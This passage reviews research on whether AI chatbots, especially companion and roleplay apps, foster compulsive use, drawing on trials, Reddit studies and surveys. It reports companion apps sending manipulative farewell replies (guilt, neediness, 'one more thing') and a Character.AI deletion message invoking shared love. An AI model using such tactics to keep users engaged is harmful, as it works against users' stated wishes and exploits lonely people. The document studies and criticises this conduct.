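Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, but a larger French experiment had a comparison group that carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their 12,365 participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Loneliness and symptoms of depression rose in that group, and life satisfaction fell. Yet Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the chatbot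 group rated its conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. This is good evidence that regular personal chats can do some harm, but the participants were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could stop.

A smaller student trial offers some evidence on whether texting a chatbot becomes a habit. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students who had texted a chatbot were less likely to keep up the routine after the study than those who had texted a stranger, but more likely than those who had kept a journal.

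The clearest experimental evidence that a chatbot can keep people from leaving comes from its replies to goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first sent 1,200 goodbyes to six companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, sent no manipulative replies.

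In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 messages after their goodbye and left after 16 seconds. Those told that the chatbot wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. With four other manipulative replies, including one in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm, people sent between 0.9 and 1.6 messages.

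Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained neither effect. In three-quarters of the conversations that continued, the person said again that they wanted to leave. The design fits part of the definition of a dark pattern quite well, since it works against what users say they want. It is also risky for the operator, because in another of the experiments manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app.

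De Freitas and colleagues distinguish these tactics from "reward loops", although curiosity about an unseen message somewhat resembles curiosity about the next regenerated answer. A single reply can satisfy curiosity about the message, whereas a user can always regenerate an answer again. An extra minute and a half at the end of a paid session is also far from compulsive use.

Neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the goodbye experiments varied regeneration, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Character.AI may already have the data for such an experiment, because it at first capped swipes for only some free users. If it chose them more or less at random, it could use its logs to check whether people with fewer swipes spent less time on the app, rewrote their messages more often or simply carried on chatting.

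## What people who report compulsive use say

No experiment has tested regeneration, so researchers have to rely on accounts from people who say they can't stop using chatbots. M. Karen Shen and colleagues collected such accounts from 14 Reddit forums for their CHI 2026 study. Shen and Yoon had already made the slot-machine argument, so they had good reason to notice anything that supported it.

The researchers searched for posts about chatbot addiction written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, screened the results by hand and included as many as three popular comments per post, for a total of 794 entries. Three coders independently read a sample of 85 and reached an agreement score of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders had disagreed mostly about people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had experienced it, so the researchers limited the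 study to self-reports. Agreement on a new sample rose to 0.78, and the coders divided up the remaining entries. In total, 334 entries qualified.

### Symptoms and types

Of those 334 self-reports, 197 described at least one symptom. Within that group, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with other activities, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said doing anything else made their chest hurt. Only 19% of all 334 self-reports described conflict, though people who didn't mention a problem may still have had it.

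Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in its usual form. Some users spent longer with chatbots, but more often they opened extra conversations or brought the chatbot new kinds of problems, which the researchers suggest counting as tolerance too. Griffiths requires all six of his components, so none of these posts would establish an addiction by his standard unless one accepts the broader definition.

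The coders could assign 224 of the entries to one of three types:

- Escapist roleplay (125 entries): the user becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and often prefers them to daily life. Of the 45 who mentioned a background factor, 22 described a history of excessive daydreaming.
- Pseudosocial companion (86 entries): the user treats the chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. Loneliness was the most common background factor.
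- Epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries): the user can't stop asking questions, even when work or health suffers.

The size of the roleplay group is compatible with the slot-machine argument, because roleplayers should be the most exposed if variable rewards lead to compulsive use. But roleplay also offers escape, favourite characters and a story to continue, and users named these as the attractions.

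The strategies that helped people cut down also suggest that the plot mattered more to them than the random replies. Among 79 entries that rated a recovery strategy, the most common approach was to stop or use the app less, which 13 people found helpful and 15 did not. Hobbies and similar outlets, such as drawing, gaming and writing stories, did better, with 18 of 19 entries describing them as helpful. Someone who writes their own story keeps the plot but gives up the random replies. Making real connections helped all four companion users who tried it and none of the three roleplayers. This evidence is weak, because games also offer many unpredictable rewards and people who have managed to quit may be more eager to post about what worked.

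### The features users blamed

Shen and colleagues also recorded which chatbot features seemed to contribute to the problem. The table covers the 93 entries that had a known type and named at least one feature. An entry could name several.

| Design element | Escapist roleplay (48) | Pseudosocial companion (37) | Epistemic rabbit hole (8) | Total (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customization | 22 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
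| Limitless nature | 17 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 13 | 1 | 18 |
| Emotional manipulation through humanlike behaviour | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| Availability | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Multiple chats | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Instantaneous feedback | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Personalization | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Uninterrupted play | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nine elements don't include regeneration, notifications or variation between answers, even though the coders drew on Shen and Yoon's 2025 paper when they set up this part of the analysis and could add categories as they read.

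The researchers connect their results to only two of the four patterns in the earlier paper, agreeable responses and immediate presentation. Agreeableness has reasonable support, especially among companion users. Immediate presentation rests on the four entries about instant feedback. In the one that Shen and colleagues quote, the user dreaded going back to Google searches because blog posts take so long to get to the point. That is a reason to like quick answers, but it has nothing to do with text appearing word by word.

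The feature in the table most similar to regeneration is running multiple chats. Some roleplayers kept several conversations going with versions of the same character, which let them restart a story or try another branch. Shen and colleagues suggest that this variety makes it harder to leave. But opening a new chat also lets the user change the premise, unlike swiping, which leaves the result entirely to chance.

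Users also objected to a Character.AI message warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message resembles the manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments and is a much clearer dark pattern than a regenerate button.

### The "AI Genie" and unpredictable rewards

Shen and colleagues attribute the reported addictions mainly to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly anything they want with minimal effort. Chatbots offer endless topics and characters, and users can shape the responses to their taste just by typing. One user was constantly thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had started. Others couldn't resist trying new ideas for prompts. In these accounts, the novelty comes largely from the user's own imagination rather than from chance.

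This is the same tension between reliable and unpredictable rewards that appears in Shen and Yoon's list. If users get exactly what they want every time, a variable-ratio schedule can't explain their compulsive use. Shen and colleagues describe the positivity of companion chatbots as "predictable".

The two ideas can be reconciled if regeneration plays a different role. With the earlier 0.2 chance that any one reply pleases, someone willing to look at ten replies will find a pleasing one 89% of the time. If the replies are two lines long, this may take less than a minute, and the app may well feel like a genie to that user. Regeneration would then encourage heavy use by making the reward dependable, which is nearly the opposite of the slot-machine mechanism.

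A defender of the slot-machine argument can reply that people don't always know what drives their behaviour. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons could not have described their reward schedules, and a gambler may credit the casino's atmosphere. Users could likewise blame their favourite characters when the real cause was unpredictability, so the lack of complaints about unpredictable answers is weak evidence against the argument. The reply is less persuasive about swiping itself, because someone who spends half the evening pressing one button would probably know that they do it, even if they didn't know why.

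One user in the study thought AI search tools had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube had, because "the variety of new responses you can get is unmatched". The coders treated the remark as an example of information seeking, which seems right, since new questions also bring new responses. Shen and colleagues paraphrased all their quotations to protect users' privacy, so we can't tell from the exact wording what the user meant.

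### Looking for swipes in studies of Character.AI

If compulsive swiping is common, it should appear among Character.AI users. Four other studies examined how these users describe the app, and none reports compulsive swiping in its findings on heavy use.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (earlier titled "Romance, Relief, and Regret"), analysed 318 posts from the main Character.AI forum by people who appeared to be 13 to 17. They found examples of all six of Griffiths's components of addiction. Frustration with one's own use appeared in 19% of posts and attachment to particular characters in 14%, but relapse appeared in only 5% and increasing use in under 2%. One researcher applied the final codes, so there is no score for agreement between coders. The researchers say that overuse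 of games and social media often involves competition, "reward cycles" or social validation, whereas companion chatbots are distinguished by a personal and emotionally immersive relationship.

In seventeen of the posts, teenagers said filters had made the replies too restricted or boring to bother with. Those users stopped when quality fell, as the search model predicts. Others grieved over deleted characters or looked for similar apps, which fits attachment better than searching or gambling.

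A larger follow-up, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), also points to attachment. It used software to sort 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about several chatbots. Some users wanted a familiar character back with the same wording and emojis, and one described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. Unpredictability upset these users. A pure slot-machine account has trouble explaining why consistency matters so much to them, although a character with a stable personality can still surprise the user with the plot. The method could easily have missed swiping, because the software needed at least 35 similar quotations to form a topic and left 38% of the quotations unsorted.

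Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, studied 2,078 Reddit posts, including 830 from discussions of "addiction". Several users shared screenshots showing 19 or more hours of Character.AI use in a day, and one described skipping classes. Some blamed the intimacy of the conversations. Others were glad of the app, including one who said it had helped them move away from more harmful addictions. One user who wrote stories with chatbots liked not knowing exactly what the chatbots would say, because it made things "a little more surprising", but this user was describing a creative hobby and didn't report any trouble stopping.

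Long hours can also have an innocent explanation. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) examined 4,172 introductions on Character.AI's official Discord server and 148 posts by users under 18. Half of the introductions gave an age between 13 and 17, and 59% of the under-18s had created a character. One teenager's roleplay had grown into three books. Young users complained about poor memory, strict filters and characters that kept turning romantic. One enjoyed seeing the "different replies" bots gave when teased, but that involved sending new provocations rather than regenerating old answers.

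The absence of swiping from these accounts is still weaker evidence than it looks. The material in Shen and colleagues, the 2025 teen study, Kieserman and colleagues and Blake and colleagues all dates from before Character.AI capped free swipes in March 2026, and people have little reason to mention a free button that always works. The Reddit researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "attached", so they may have missed posts about losing an evening to swiping that didn't use such words. A simple check would be to search the original posts for "swipe", "regenerate" and "re-roll", then read what people say about stopping. No one appears to have published the results of such a search.

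### Surveys and the dispute over "addiction"

Surveys can reach people who would never post about a chatbot problem. Shen and colleagues cite research linking chatbot dependence to depression and anxiety and, moderately, to smartphone and internet dependence. In that research, people who mainly used chatbots to find information reported better well-being. Other studies they cite link problematic use to loneliness, low self-esteem and anxiety about relationships. These are only correlations, like the link between use and dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. One of the dependence scales was also designed for Chinese college students, so its scores may mean something different among teenagers on a roleplay app.

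Namvarpour and colleagues note that critics also object that existing questionnaires borrow from models of drug abuse, and that heavy use isn't harmful unless it causes distress or impairment. Someone who thinks about a story all day and feels sad when the site goes down could score highly without having a disorder.

According to Shen and colleagues, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in their 2025 review, *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, because they found too little evidence that people suffered negative consequences or couldn't function normally. Ala Yankouskaya, Magnus Liebherr and Raian Ali were more worried, and called the same year for research into how support from chatbots might turn into dependence. The two positions are compatible, since the lack of evidence is a good reason to do that research.

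Shen and colleagues answer the critics with Reddit accounts of lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit. They agree that researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into a disease, but argue that ignoring real problems also does harm. Their examples show that some people believe chatbots have seriously disrupted their lives, but don't establish a new disorder. For comparison, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, typically over 12 months. Few Reddit posts contain enough detail to check all these criteria, and no clinician examined the people who wrote them.

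The disagreement may also come partly from looking at different products. The critics questioned "ChatGPT addiction", while most of the cases that Shen and colleagues could classify involved roleplay or companionship. Only 13 were of the question-asking type, which best matches ordinary use of a general chatbot. The evidence for compulsive use of companion chatbots could therefore be fairly strong even if "ChatGPT addiction" remains doubtful.

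### How common it is, and what causes it

Reddit posts can't show how common compulsive use is. Kieserman and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 million active users for Character.AI. If 1% of them struggled to stop, that would be 200,000 people, and if 0.01% did, it would be 2,000. Either number could produce the few hundred posts in these studies, because nobody knows what share of people with a problem write about it in public. Shen and colleagues' figure of 55% for preoccupation describes only people who had already reported symptoms, so it can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

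The posts are better evidence about what the experience is like. Someone trying to quit may be more candid in an anonymous post than in an interview, and similar stories of reinstalling the app recur across forums. But posters may exaggerate, joke or pick up the language of addiction from each other. Researchers usually can't confirm their ages, and the teen studies used a language model to find posts that seemed to come from teenagers.

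Causes are even harder to establish, because most of these studies have no comparison group. Customization ranks first among the design elements, but people who use chatbots happily may like it just as much. To find out whether regeneration contributes to compulsive use, researchers could compare people who struggle to stop with people who spend as many hours on the same app and don't. If the first group regenerated far more often per message, even after answers they liked, that would be the first direct sign of a link. Researchers would still have to rule out that people who already felt compelled to use the app regenerated more as a result.
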